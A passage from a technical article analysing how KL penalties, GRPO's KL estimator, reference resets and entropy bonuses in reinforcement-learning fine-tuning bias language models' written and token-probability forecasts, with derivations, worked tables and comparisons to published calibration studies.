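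Let r be the reference model's probability of "Yes". The KL divergence is q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)), and its slope is logit q − logit r, where logit q means ln(q/(1 − q)). The slope of the expected negative Brier score is 2(p − q). At the best report the two balance:

p = q + (β/2)(logit q − logit r)

With a belief of 90 percent and a reference probability of 60 percent, the best reports in this format are 89.9, 89.6 and 87.0 percent at coefficients of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.04. The same coefficients moved the written forecasts in the running example much further, to 88.6, 84.0 and 70.0 percent.

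The difference comes from how unusual the truthful output is for the reference model. That model rarely writes "90%", because its written forecasts cluster around 60 percent with a spread of 10 points. But it already answers "Yes" 60 percent of the time, so raising that to 90 percent is a modest change. At the believed probability of 90 percent, the slope of the penalty is 30β for the written forecast and 1.8β for the token probability.

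A reference model that is nearly certain of the wrong answer pulls the forecast more strongly. If r is 1 percent instead of 60 percent, the best report when β is 0.04 falls to about 78 percent.

Under the log score, the best report q satisfies p = q + βq(1 − q)(logit q − logit r), where p is the probability of the event, r is the reference model's forecast and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The factor q(1 − q) is small near 0 and 100 percent, so the penalty moves confident forecasts less. With p at 90 percent, r at 60 percent and β at 0.04, the best report is 89.3 percent, compared with 87.0 percent under the Brier score.

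*this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a small model that returns a probability for each of several options, and uses a Brier score that sums the squared errors across them. If a KL penalty were added to that score for a yes-or-no question, β/4 would replace β/2 in the first condition, and the penalty would move the forecast about half as much.

### The penalty in GRPO's usual code

The calculations above assume that the code really applies the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Often it does not. Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the responses they sample. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio ln(policy/ref) of the sampled response. GRPO uses another one, which varies less from sample to sample:

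ref/policy − 1 − ln(ref/policy)

Both estimates are right on average. Training, however, depends on the slope of the penalty, and for that it matters where the program puts the estimate. GRPO puts it in the loss, the quantity that the program differentiates, and holds the sampled response fixed. The slope of the estimate is then (1 − ref/policy) times the slope of ln(policy). Averaged over responses from the policy, the "1" contributes nothing, because probabilities always add up to one. The rest is minus the sum of ref × the slope of ln(policy). This is the slope of the divergence in the opposite direction, of the reference model from the policy. Tang and Munos call the mismatch a bug, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same reversed slope. (Papers disagree about which direction to call "forward" and which "reverse".)

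The reversed penalty has a different optimum. Training now maximizes the sum of policy(q) × S(q) plus β times the sum of ref(q) × ln policy(q), with probabilities that add up to one. Raising the probability of any report must then bring the same gain, Λ:

S(q) + β × ref(q)/policy(q) = Λ

and therefore

policy(q) = β × ref(q) / (Λ − S(q))

Under the Brier score, the denominator is c + (q − p)², where c is a positive constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This fraction replaces the exponential factor and falls much more slowly as q moves away from p.

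Vojnovic and Yun reached their result by a different route, looking for policies that a GRPO update leaves unchanged. Their condition is

ref(q) = policy(q) × [1 − (S(q) − average score)/β]

for the version that subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, in the limit of large groups. Rearranged, it is the same formula with Λ = β + average score. It also shows that c equals β minus the average squared distance from the belief. The penalty can therefore never add more than β to the expected Brier loss.

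In the running example, with whole-number percentages and a β of 0.005, about 84 percent of the best policy's reports are exactly 90. The rest form a long tail that extends to the reference model's usual answers, and about 5 percent of all reports are 70 or lower. Under the textbook penalty, only about 4 percent of reports are exactly 90, but just 0.1 percent are 70 or lower. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same optimum and gives an inequality that limits such tails. Applied here, the inequality implies that reports at least d away from the belief have a total probability of at most β/d². For a distance of 20 points (d = 0.2), this limit is 12.5 percent, well above the actual figure of about 5 percent.

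The effect on the average depends on the forecast's format. For a token probability, the slope of the reversed penalty is (q − r)/(q(1 − q)), so the condition under the Brier score becomes p = q + (β/2)(q − r)/(q(1 − q)).

| β | Written, textbook penalty | Written, GRPO's penalty | Token probability, textbook penalty | Token probability, GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 88.6% | 89.6% | 89.9% | 89.8% |
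| 0.005 | 84.0% | 88.0% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| 0.04 | 70.0% | 74.6% | 87.0% | 85.8% |

GRPO's version of the KL penalty reduces the bias of the average written forecast but occasionally produces reports that are far off. It slightly increases the bias of token probabilities. Under the log score, the forecast given by the token probabilities is the weighted average (p + βr)/(1 + β), where p is the true probability, r is the reference model's probability and β is the penalty coefficient.

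Researchers have tested the theory, though not on forecasts, and their results support it. Tang and Munos trained policies over 100 options with random rewards and found that GRPO's version of the penalty converged to the reversed optimum, not the textbook one. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a β of 0.001, the two versions gave similar results. They suspect that the policy had stayed so close to the reference model that the two divergences were nearly equal. In the running example at a β of 0.005, the best policy under the textbook penalty has a divergence of about 3.3, which is too large for the two divergences to agree.

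*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested four combinations of KL estimate and placement on mathematics problems, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives the correct slope for the whole response, and training was stable. Putting the log-ratio in the loss gives a slope of zero on average, so β has no systematic effect and only adds noise, and some of those runs became unstable. With GRPO's estimate, training was stable when the estimate was in the loss but partly or completely collapsed when it was in the reward. At a β of 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model did better with the log-ratio in the reward than with GRPO's estimate in the loss. Its scores were on average 6 percent higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests and 19 percent higher on science questions outside its training. Readers can therefore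 infer little about bias from a published coefficient unless the recipe also states which estimate the program used and where.

Subtracting the group's average score also raises the effective KL coefficient when the penalty is in the loss, because it shrinks the score's part of the update but not the penalty's. With eight answers per group, a β of 0.005 acts like 0.0057. *SanSi* (2026) derives the same shrinkage for a token-probability model trained on sampled answers.

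Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, as the original GRPO does, has a much larger effect. Vojnovic and Yun find that for large groups this multiplies β by that standard deviation. If the reports for a question have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 84 percent, the Brier scores have a standard deviation of about 0.016 when the event happens and 0.084 when it does not. A β of 0.005 then acts like 0.00008 in the first case and 0.0004 in the second. The division nearly removes the pull toward the reference model, but it also pushes forecasts toward the extremes, a separate distortion that Turtel and colleagues observed in 2025.

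### Fixed and reset reference models

Some training runs replace the reference model from time to time with a copy of the current policy. Suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum under the textbook penalty. After the first round the policy is proportional to ref(q) × exp(S(q)/β). That policy becomes the reference for the second round, which multiplies it by exp(S(q)/β) again. After k rounds the policy is proportional to

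ref(q) × exp(kS(q)/β)

which is the optimum for the original reference model with a coefficient of β/k. In the running example with a β of 0.04:

| Completed rounds | Acts like a β of | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 75.0% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 80.0% |
| 8 | 0.005 | 84.0% |
| 40 | 0.001 | 88.6% |

Token probabilities recover faster. With a β of 0.04, the best report is 87.0 percent after one round and 89.5 percent after two, whereas halving β with a fixed reference would give only 88.4 percent. Each further round leaves a little under a fifth of the previous error. The β/k rule does not hold exactly for written forecasts under GRPO's reversed penalty, because each round multiplies the policy by a fraction instead of an exponential, but the tail still shrinks each round.

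In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study resets for a different reason, which is to speed up learning. They note that with a fixed reference, the policy can come close to the highest reward only if the penalty is weak. They also construct a problem where the starting model finds a best answer within six attempts on average, yet basic policy-gradient training needs exponentially many steps to do so, however strong or weak the penalty is. Early in training, the probability of the best answer collapses even as the average reward rises. Repeated resets avoid this, and they let the policy approach the optimum even with a strong penalty in every round.

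The formulas in this section give the policy that training would reach if it ran to convergence. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that developers rarely train models that long, so policies tend to stay near their starting point even without an explicit penalty. A forecast that is still too close to the reference model's may therefore reflect a short run as much as a large β.

With a very strong penalty, each round changes the model little. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) continued training a mathematics model from its best checkpoint, which they also used as the reference. With a β of 1, its performance stagnated. In the running example, one full round at that coefficient would move the average forecast from 60 to only 60.6 percent, and reaching 84 percent would take 200 rounds.

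## How an entropy bonus moves the forecast

An entropy bonus rewards randomness, so its effect depends on what the policy randomizes. When the model writes its forecast as a number, the bonus makes that number vary from one answer to the next, mostly around the model's belief. When the forecast is the model's probability of answering "Yes", the bonus pushes it toward 50 percent.

### Written forecasts scatter around the belief

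The entropy of a policy over N possible reports equals ln N minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, which gives every report the same probability. Because ln N is fixed, a bonus with weight λ has the same optimum as a KL penalty with weight λ and a uniform reference model. *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) describes the bonus in this way, as a penalty for leaving a default policy that happens to be uniform. The exponential formula for the KL penalty then loses its reference factor:

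best(q) = exp(S(q)/λ) / Z

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives this form from axioms about choice. On that account, a designer includes the bonus to make the agent value its own ability to choose. A forecaster with a single belief to report has little use for that ability after training.

Under the Brier score, the formula gives a bell curve centered on the belief p with variance λ/2, cut off at 0 and 100 percent. The most likely report is still p, but the cutoff nearer to p removes more of the curve, which moves the average report toward 50 percent.

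Under the log score, the reports follow a Beta distribution whose peak is also at p, with

average report = (p + λ) / (1 + 2λ)

Like the formula for the KL penalty, this pools two sets of events, but the second set has just one event that happened and one that did not.

For a belief of 90 percent, and treating reports as continuous, the calculation gives:

| λ | Average report, Brier | Standard deviation, Brier | Average report, log | Standard deviation, log |
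|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.0% | 2.2 points | 89.9% | 1.0 points |
| 0.005 | 89.7% | 4.7 points | 89.6% | 2.1 points |
| 0.04 | 84.2% | 10.4 points | 87.0% | 6.3 points |

At a λ of 0.005, the entropy bonus increases the expected Brier loss of a single forecast almost entirely through scatter, which adds 0.0022, while the shift in the average adds less than 0.00001. In the running example, a KL penalty with the same coefficient lowered the average to 84 percent because the reference model favored 60 percent instead of giving all reports equal probability.

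The average written forecast moves much further when the belief is close to 0 or 100 percent. With a belief of 1 percent and a λ of 0.01, the average forecast is about 6 percent under the Brier score and 2 percent under the log score, although 1 percent remains the most likely forecast in both cases.

General results on regularization give only loose guarantees here. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, restate a known result that such a term can reduce expected reward by at most λ times the divergence of an optimal policy from the reference. For 101 whole-number percentages and a uniform reference, this bound is λ × ln 101. At a λ of 0.005, it is 0.023, ten times the actual loss.

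Müller and Cayci also prove that with a finite set of actions, the loss shrinks exponentially as λ falls. In a one-step problem, the speed depends on the reward gap between the best and second-best actions. Under the Brier score, that gap is only 0.0001 for forecasts in whole-number percentages. With a belief of 90 percent, the best policy answers exactly "90" only 8 percent of the time when λ is 0.005, and 56 percent of the time when λ is 0.0001.

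"Entropy regularization" can also refer to a different penalty. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) penalizes the mutual information between what forecasters know and what they report. The best reports again follow a distribution with an exponential form, but the reference is the forecaster's own distribution of reports over all questions, so the penalty pulls each forecast toward the ones the forecaster usually makes.

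### Scores that penalize one side more

The averages fall below 90 percent under the log score for a different reason than under the Brier score. At a belief of 90 percent, reporting 95 lowers the expected log score by 0.021, while reporting 85 lowers it by only 0.011. With a λ of 0.005, the best policy therefore reports 85 about seven times as often as 95, which pulls the average down even though few reports come near the upper limit.

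Any score that treats the two sides unequally turns scatter into bias in this way. Expanding the exponential formula for small λ, away from the limits, gives

shift of the average = λ × the slope of 1/G″ at p

where G″ is the curvature that also determined the shift under other added terms. For the Brier score, 1/G″ is one half at every belief, so its slope is zero. For the log score, it is p(1 − p), with slope 1 − 2p, which moves the average toward 50 percent from both sides.

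Other proper scores, including some of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested, push the average report in one direction at every belief. Their Brier-log hybrid, which penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, pays q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its 1/G″ is 1 − p, so the average report is p − λ, or half a percentage point too low at a λ of 0.005. Their Overconfidence-1000 reward has the opposite asymmetry and is much flatter. At the same λ, it turns a belief of 50 percent into an average report of about 53 percent.

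The most likely report equals the belief under all of these rewards, so the bias shows up only in the average report. Some scatter also remains in models trained without a bonus, so the same mechanism may have contributed to the errors that Tan and colleagues observed on the side with the lower penalty.

### Token probabilities move toward 50 percent

For a token-probability forecast, the entropy is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and its slope is −logit q. The bonus therefore pushes q down when it is above 50 percent and up when it is below. Setting the total slope to zero gives

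p = q + (λ/2) logit q under the Brier score

p = q + λq(1 − q) logit q under the log score

These are the conditions for a KL penalty with a reference probability of 50 percent. With a λ of 0.01, the best reports are:

| Belief | Report, Brier score | Report, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 1.05% |
| 10% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| 90% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
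| 99% | 97.2% | 98.95% |

Under the Brier score, the shift grows as the probability approaches 0 or 1, because the entropy curve steepens without limit there while the score's curvature stays the same. Even an event the forecaster considers impossible gets a forecast of 2 percent. For events with a 1 percent chance, a user who relies on the forecast would prepare for almost three times as many as will happen.

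Under the log score, the curvature also rises toward the extremes, and it rises faster than the slope of the entropy. The size of the shift is λ × q(1 − q) × |logit q|. The part multiplying λ peaks at 0.224, at reports of about 18 and 82 percent, so at a λ of 0.01 the shift is at most 0.0022, or about a fifth of a percentage point.

Unlike the scatter of written forecasts, this shift remains however many answers the user samples.

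### Rewards for correct answers only

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, only the entropy bonus keeps a token probability from going to 0 or 100 percent.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze how such a collapse unfolds. An outcome that is already more likely gets a larger update, which makes it more likely still. For a yes-or-no question, their equation implies that the log-odds of "Yes" change at a rate proportional to

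2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

A belief of 51 percent therefore leads to the same forecast as one of 99 percent, only more slowly.

The collapse result applies only while expected reward is the whole objective. With an entropy bonus, the slope of the total is 2p − 1 − λ logit q, and it is zero at

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/λ))

The forecast is now between 0 and 100 percent and rises with the belief. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that an entropy bonus may serve as a proxy for calibration, because it discourages extreme probabilities on any single token. The formula shows how well that could work:

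| λ | Report at a belief of 70% | Report at a belief of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 69.0% |

With λ at 0.5, the forecast is almost right for a belief of 70 percent but seven points too low for a belief of 90. No single coefficient makes the forecast match every belief, because a match at belief p requires a λ of (2p − 1)/logit p, which is 0.47 at 70 percent, 0.36 at 90 and 0.21 at 99. A compromise of 0.4 gives forecasts of 73, 88 and 92 percent for these three beliefs, so the errors are tolerable in the middle of the range but large for near-certain events. At 0.01, the bonus has almost no effect, and beliefs of 70 and 90 percent both become forecasts of almost 100.

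The method described earlier, subtracting the probability of the sampled answer from the reward, works better than tuning the bonus. *SanSi* compares this method with ordinary supervised training in three pairs of runs. Accuracy was about the same, at 71.6 to 71.7 percent with reinforcement learning and 71.3 to 72.6 percent with supervised training. The ECE was lower with reinforcement learning in all three pairs (0.093 against 0.099, 0.071 against 0.100, and 0.064 against 0.079).

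A correctness-only reward fails differently when the model writes its confidence as a number, because the reward doesn't depend on that number. At the optimum, an entropy bonus would make every number from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. In practice, the number may stay high. When Tan and colleagues trained models on correctness alone and still asked for a written confidence, those models were the most overconfident in the comparison.

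### Both terms together

When training uses a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, the best policy for written forecasts is

best(q) = ref(q)^(β/(β + λ)) × exp(S(q)/(β + λ)) / Z

The entropy bonus flattens the reference model's distribution and the score's exponential factor by the same proportion. The most likely report maximizes S(q) + β ln ref(q), so it does not depend on λ.

In the bell-curve case under the Brier score, the average does not depend on λ either, as long as the limits at 0 and 100 percent are far enough away. The reference weight w stays the same, but the variance of the policy's reports grows from ws², where s is the reference model's spread, to

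ws² × (1 + λ/β)

In the running example with a β of 0.005, adding a λ of 0.005 raises the standard deviation from 4.5 to 6.3 points. The upper limit lowers the average by only 0.1 point. Raising the entropy bonus therefore cannot fix forecasts that stay too close to the reference model's answers, although the greater variety of answers might look like progress.

Under the log score with a Beta(a, b) reference, the entropy bonus changes the average report to (p + βa + λ)/(1 + β(a + b) + 2λ). With the matched reference used earlier, Beta(13.8, 9.2), and β and λ both set to 0.005, the bonus lowers the average report from 86.9 to 86.6 percent.

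For token probabilities, the two terms do add up. The condition under the Brier score is

p = q + (β/2)(logit q − logit r) + (λ/2) logit q

where r is the reference model's probability of "Yes". With a belief of 90 percent, r at 60 percent and both coefficients at 0.005, the report is 89.1 percent, compared with 89.6 for the penalty alone and 89.5 for the bonus alone. If the reference model is more extreme than the belief, the terms oppose each other. With r at 99 percent and the same belief, they cancel when λ is about 1.09 times β, but for other beliefs the balance is different.

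### What "uniform" means for a language model

The calculations for written forecasts assume that the bonus applies to the reported number and treats every percentage alike. In practice, the bonus applies to tokens, and a uniform distribution over tokens or strings is not uniform over forecasts.

Suppose a model writes probabilities as decimals with one or two decimal places. It can write 90 percent as "0.9" or "0.90", but 87 percent only as "0.87". If the bonus covers the whole string, each spelling counts as a separate output, so multiples of 10 percent get twice the weight. With a belief of 87 percent and a λ of 0.005, the Brier score alone would make the model about 0.84 times as likely to report 90 percent as 87 percent. The second spelling raises this ratio to 1.67, so the most likely forecast is no longer 87 percent. If the code computes entropy one token at a time, the effect also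 depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens, because changing the first digit moves the forecast much more than changing the second.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the entropy of a whole response, the average entropy of its tokens, and the entropy of the answers extracted from many responses. Only the last matches the calculations for written forecasts, but training objectives use the other two. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, sums the entropy over all tokens, while Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, average it over the response's length.

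Summing the token entropies gives a much larger bonus than averaging them. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a completely random token has an entropy of ln 150,000, or 11.9. If λ is 0.005, a response of 1,000 random tokens earns a bonus of about 60 if the code sums the entropies, and about 0.06 if it averages them and counts the score in full. Averaging also weakens the bonus on the forecast itself, because each token of the number then gets an effective λ of 0.000005. If the code also averages the score's part of the update over tokens, as the original GRPO does, the length cancels and the bonus has the same weight relative to the score as it does with the sum.

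A bonus of 0.06 is too small to make nonsense worthwhile in mathematics, because a model that writes nonsense loses a reward of 1 on every problem it could have solved. Forecasting scores differ by much less. On the 2026 test set of Turtel and colleagues, giving the base rate for every question would have scored only 0.018 worse than the untrained model. A policy that wrote random text and then the base rate could therefore earn a higher total reward than one that reasoned. The bonus would then damage the model's belief as well as its report, because the model would have lost the reasoning it needs to distinguish between questions.

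Training can reach such a state even when it is not the optimum. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy coefficient of 0.005. By step 40, its entropy had risen so sharply that its probabilities for the first token were nearly uniform over the vocabulary and its answers were mostly meaningless. This did not happen with a coefficient of 0.001. They attribute the rise to uncertainty accumulating along the response, as a few uncertain early tokens make later ones more uncertain.

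Shen attributes the problem to the number of useless options. The bonus pulls every token's probability toward one divided by the vocabulary size, and the bound on the resulting loss grows with λ, response length, and the logarithm of the vocabulary size. In a synthetic task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal but not when fewer than five were. A written forecast resembles the case with few optimal actions, because only a handful of numbers near the model's belief score well.

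### When probability leaks to invalid outputs

Under an entropy bonus, the best policy gives every action some probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) call such a policy non-vanishing in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A forecasting model's actions include outputs that are not forecasts. Each may be very unlikely, but there are many of them, and their total probability depends on how the trainer scores them.

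*FutureWorld* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on the Brier score, gives an invalid probability a reward of −1, the worst possible. In their 2025 runs, Turtel and colleagues used the same value in one scheme and −0.25 in another, which they chose to avoid training collapse. A forecast of 50 percent also earns −0.25, whatever the outcome. Under the milder scheme, a forecaster who believes the probability is 50 percent therefore earns the same reward for an invalid answer as for an honest one. For any other believed probability p, the invalid answer earns (p − 0.5)² less on average.

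Suppose that 100,000 meaningless tokens could take the place of the number, with a λ of 0.005 and no KL penalty. The exponential formula then gives the share of invalid answers:

| Belief | Invalid answers score −0.25 | Invalid answers score −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99% | practically 0 |
| 70% | 73% | practically 0 |
| 80% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 90% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The milder scheme would make the model stop giving valid answers to exactly the questions it is uncertain about. An evaluator who dropped invalid answers would then be left mostly with forecasts on questions where the model's beliefs are extreme.

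A KL penalty reduces this leak because the reference model rarely writes meaningless tokens, but an entropy bonus weakens this effect. When the two coefficients are equal, the exponent on the reference model's probability is one half. If the reference model is 10,000 times less likely to write a meaningless token than a valid number, the token is only 100 times less likely under the combined optimum, before accounting for the scores.

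Jiang et al. and Shen both restrict the entropy bonus to tokens that the model already considers likely. When the model is about to write a number, the bonus then pushes it toward a roughly uniform distribution over plausible numbers. This avoids rewarding meaningless tokens, but the forecasts still scatter.

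## When the result is hedging and when it is inherited miscalibration

A KL penalty moves a model's average written forecast from its belief toward the reference model's usual report, by a fraction w of the distance between them, called the reference weight. The trained model therefore hedges if the reference model reports about 50 percent on every question, and it keeps part of any overconfidence the reference model has. Other features of training can produce either pattern without any penalty, so a calibration curve alone is not enough to identify the cause.

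### Which way the reference model pulls

In the running example, w was 0.2 when β was 0.005. If the reference model's reports average 50 percent on every question, a belief of 90 percent becomes 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent, and a belief of 10 percent becomes 18 percent. If the reference model instead reports 95 percent where the belief is 70 percent, the forecast becomes 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75 percent. The reference model is 25 points too high, and the trained model inherits a fifth of that error, or 5 points.

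The next table applies the same w to three kinds of reference model. The overconfident model multiplies the log-odds of each belief by 3.5, which turns 70 percent into 95 percent.

| Belief | Reference always near 50% | Overconfident reference | Reference always near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 18% | 8% | 26% |
| 30% | 34% | 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| 70% | 66% | 75% | 74% |
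| 90% | 82% | 92% | 90% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |

The figures also hold under the log score when the reference reports follow a Beta distribution, because the formula is again a weighted average. A w of 0.2 then corresponds to a different β.

If the beliefs match the true frequencies, the table also gives the calibration curves, which plot how often events happen against the forecast. With a reference near 50 percent, the curve is a straight line steeper than the diagonal. Forecasts of 18 percent come true 10 percent of the time, forecasts of 82 percent come true 90 percent of the time, and the model never forecasts below 10 or above 90 percent. With the overconfident reference, the curve is flatter than the diagonal in the middle, where forecasts of 75 percent come true 70 percent of the time. With a reference near 90 percent, forecasts of 90 percent are correct and all lower ones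 are too high. The ECE does not show these differences because it ignores the direction of each gap. For beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would be 0.05 with the reference near 50 percent and 0.03 with the overconfident one.

Even a perfectly calibrated reference model causes errors if its forecasts use less information than the trained model's. Suppose it assigns 70 percent to each event in a group, and 70 percent of them happen, while the trained model has learned that half of the events have a 90 percent chance and the other half 50 percent. With a w of 0.2, the trained model forecasts 86 and 54 percent. Both forecasts move toward 70 percent, so the model hedges on the likelier events and overstates the chance of the others.

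A pull toward the middle makes forecasts of rare events too high. If 1,000 events each have a 1 percent chance, about 10 will happen, but forecasts of 10.8 percent imply that 108 will. An evaluator who sees so many false alarms may call the model overconfident when it is hedging.

Hedging does not explain every such case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated its chances of resolving them. It solved 9 of 87, or 10 percent, but its estimates averaged 62 percent. In the lowest band, the estimates averaged 52.5 percent, and the model solved 5 percent of those problems. A pull toward 50 percent cannot raise an estimate above 50 percent, so something else must have raised these estimates.

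### What starting models report

Most runs use the starting model as the reference, so its calibration indicates which kind of miscalibration a KL penalty would preserve. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested language models on 1,614 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. The written forecasts of Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B had expected calibration errors between 0.104 and 0.164, compared with 0.055 for the human crowd, and the models' calibration curves showed overconfidence. A KL penalty toward such a model would mostly preserve overconfidence.

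Dai and colleagues also tested two forecasters that other teams had trained from the Qwen models with reinforcement learning. OpenForecaster-8B was rewarded for accuracy and its Brier score, and Future-as-a-label-32B was rewarded for its log score. The table compares each forecaster with its starting model, and includes results on 3,208 questions from a third platform, Kalshi.

| Model | ECE on Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE on Kalshi |
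|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (starting model) | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.046 | 0.159 |

The trained models have about half of their starting models' error on Metaculus and about two fifths on Polymarket. If all of the remaining error came from the starting models, w, the weight on the starting model's reports, would be about 0.5 and 0.4. That assumption is unsafe, because on Kalshi the 32-billion-parameter model became worse calibrated than its starting model. This could not happen if its forecasts were averages of well-calibrated beliefs and the starting model's reports, so its beliefs on those questions must have been miscalibrated.

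Other tests also find overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), every model was overconfident on Kalshi questions, with ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat a constant forecast of the 40 percent base rate. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that models revise their forecasts too little when given news from after their training. Revising too little can make a forecast look hedged even when no KL or entropy term is added to the reward.

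Models' stated confidence in their own answers clusters at the top of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. In all three models, fewer than 5 percent of the confidence statements were below 0.5, and most wrong answers also came with high confidence. These models resemble the reference near 90 percent in the first table.

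Token probabilities start out more extreme. When Dai and colleagues let models reason and then read the probability of "Yes", the results were often close to 0 or 100 percent, and the ECEs ranged from 0.220 to 0.265. A KL penalty passes on little of this error, because its pull on a token probability depends on log-odds. If the model's belief is 70 percent, the reference probability is 99 percent and β is 0.005, the best report under the Brier score is 70.9 percent. With the same belief and β, a written forecast would be 82.5 percent if the reference averaged 95 percent with a spread of 5 points.

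### Hedging in the AIA Forecaster

The strongest evidence of hedging comes from Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*. Their system, based mainly on OpenAI's o3 model, combines forecasts from ten independent agents that search the news. They report that models turn a true probability of 85 percent into about 60. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this, but they do not test it. In one example, o3 estimated a more than 99 percent chance that a swimming record would survive any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98 to 97 percent, and its output described the change as a hedge against small unknown risks.

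Their evidence for a systematic effect is that more extreme forecasts score better. They multiplied the log-odds of each average forecast by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 60 percent into 67 and 85 percent into 95. On 498 questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, and a factor of 2.27 would have done slightly better on the system's final forecasts. If a penalty toward a 50 percent reference had caused the hedging, the factor needed to correct forecasts near 50 percent would be 1/(1 − w), where w is the weight on the reference. Factors of 1.73 and 2.27 would then imply weights of 0.42 and 0.56.

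The human results make this explanation doubtful, because human forecasters are not trained with a KL penalty. Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, and the best factor was 1.72.

Averaging forecasts can cause hedging even when none of the individual forecasts is hedged. Suppose an event starts with even odds and two independent clues each multiply the odds in its favor by four. One agent finds the first clue, another finds the second, and both correctly report 80 percent. A forecaster with both clues would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent, but the average of the two reports is still 80 percent.

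Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same √3 correction to single forecasts from GPT-5.1 with news search. The correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6 percent. This fits the idea that averaging caused much of the earlier hedging, but the model and the questions had also changed. The swimming example shows that a single run can hedge too, so averaging is unlikely to be the only cause.

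### Inheritance without a penalty

A trained model can keep its earlier behavior even when no term in the reward favors keeping it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards for accurate answers and calibrated confidence. Their stated training objective has no KL term and no entropy bonus, so inheritance does not seem to require a penalty.

They followed three of the rewards through training: RLCR (the Brier-based reward of Damani and colleagues), CoCA and DCPO. The ECE fell from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, but the models' confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, fell from 71–74 percent to 64–68 percent. Across eight answers to the same question, the models gave only about five distinct confidence values or fewer.

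On the mathematics benchmarks in the final evaluation, however, the AUROC rose from 72 percent before RLCR training to 82 percent after it. Training used only questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, and right and wrong answers to such questions may be harder to tell apart.

After RLCR training, the models still often gave the same few confidence values, with the three most common making up 68 percent of confidence statements on the mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

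Such a model can look calibrated when the confidence it usually states happens to match its accuracy. The DCPO model answered 83 percent of questions correctly on DROP, a reading test, with an ECE of 0.023. On WebQuestions, it answered 25 percent correctly, with an ECE of 0.570.

Wang and colleagues explain the persistence with a short proof. Let a softmax policy write confidence value i with probability πᵢ, and let uᵢ be the expected score of that value. The slope of the average score with respect to the value's logit, the number that sets its probability, is

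πᵢ × (uᵢ − average score)

A value that the model rarely writes therefore has a small slope, however good the value is. If one value has probability 1 − ε, the absolute slopes for all values sum to at most 2ε under the Brier score.

For example, suppose the true chance is 70 percent and the policy writes "95" with probability 0.98 and "70" with probability 0.02. Reporting 95 instead of 70 raises the expected Brier score by 0.0625. The slope for "70" is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.0625 = 0.0012, about one-thirteenth of the 0.0156 it would be if both values were equally likely. With eight answers per question, 85 percent of the groups would contain no "70" and so give no signal in its favor.

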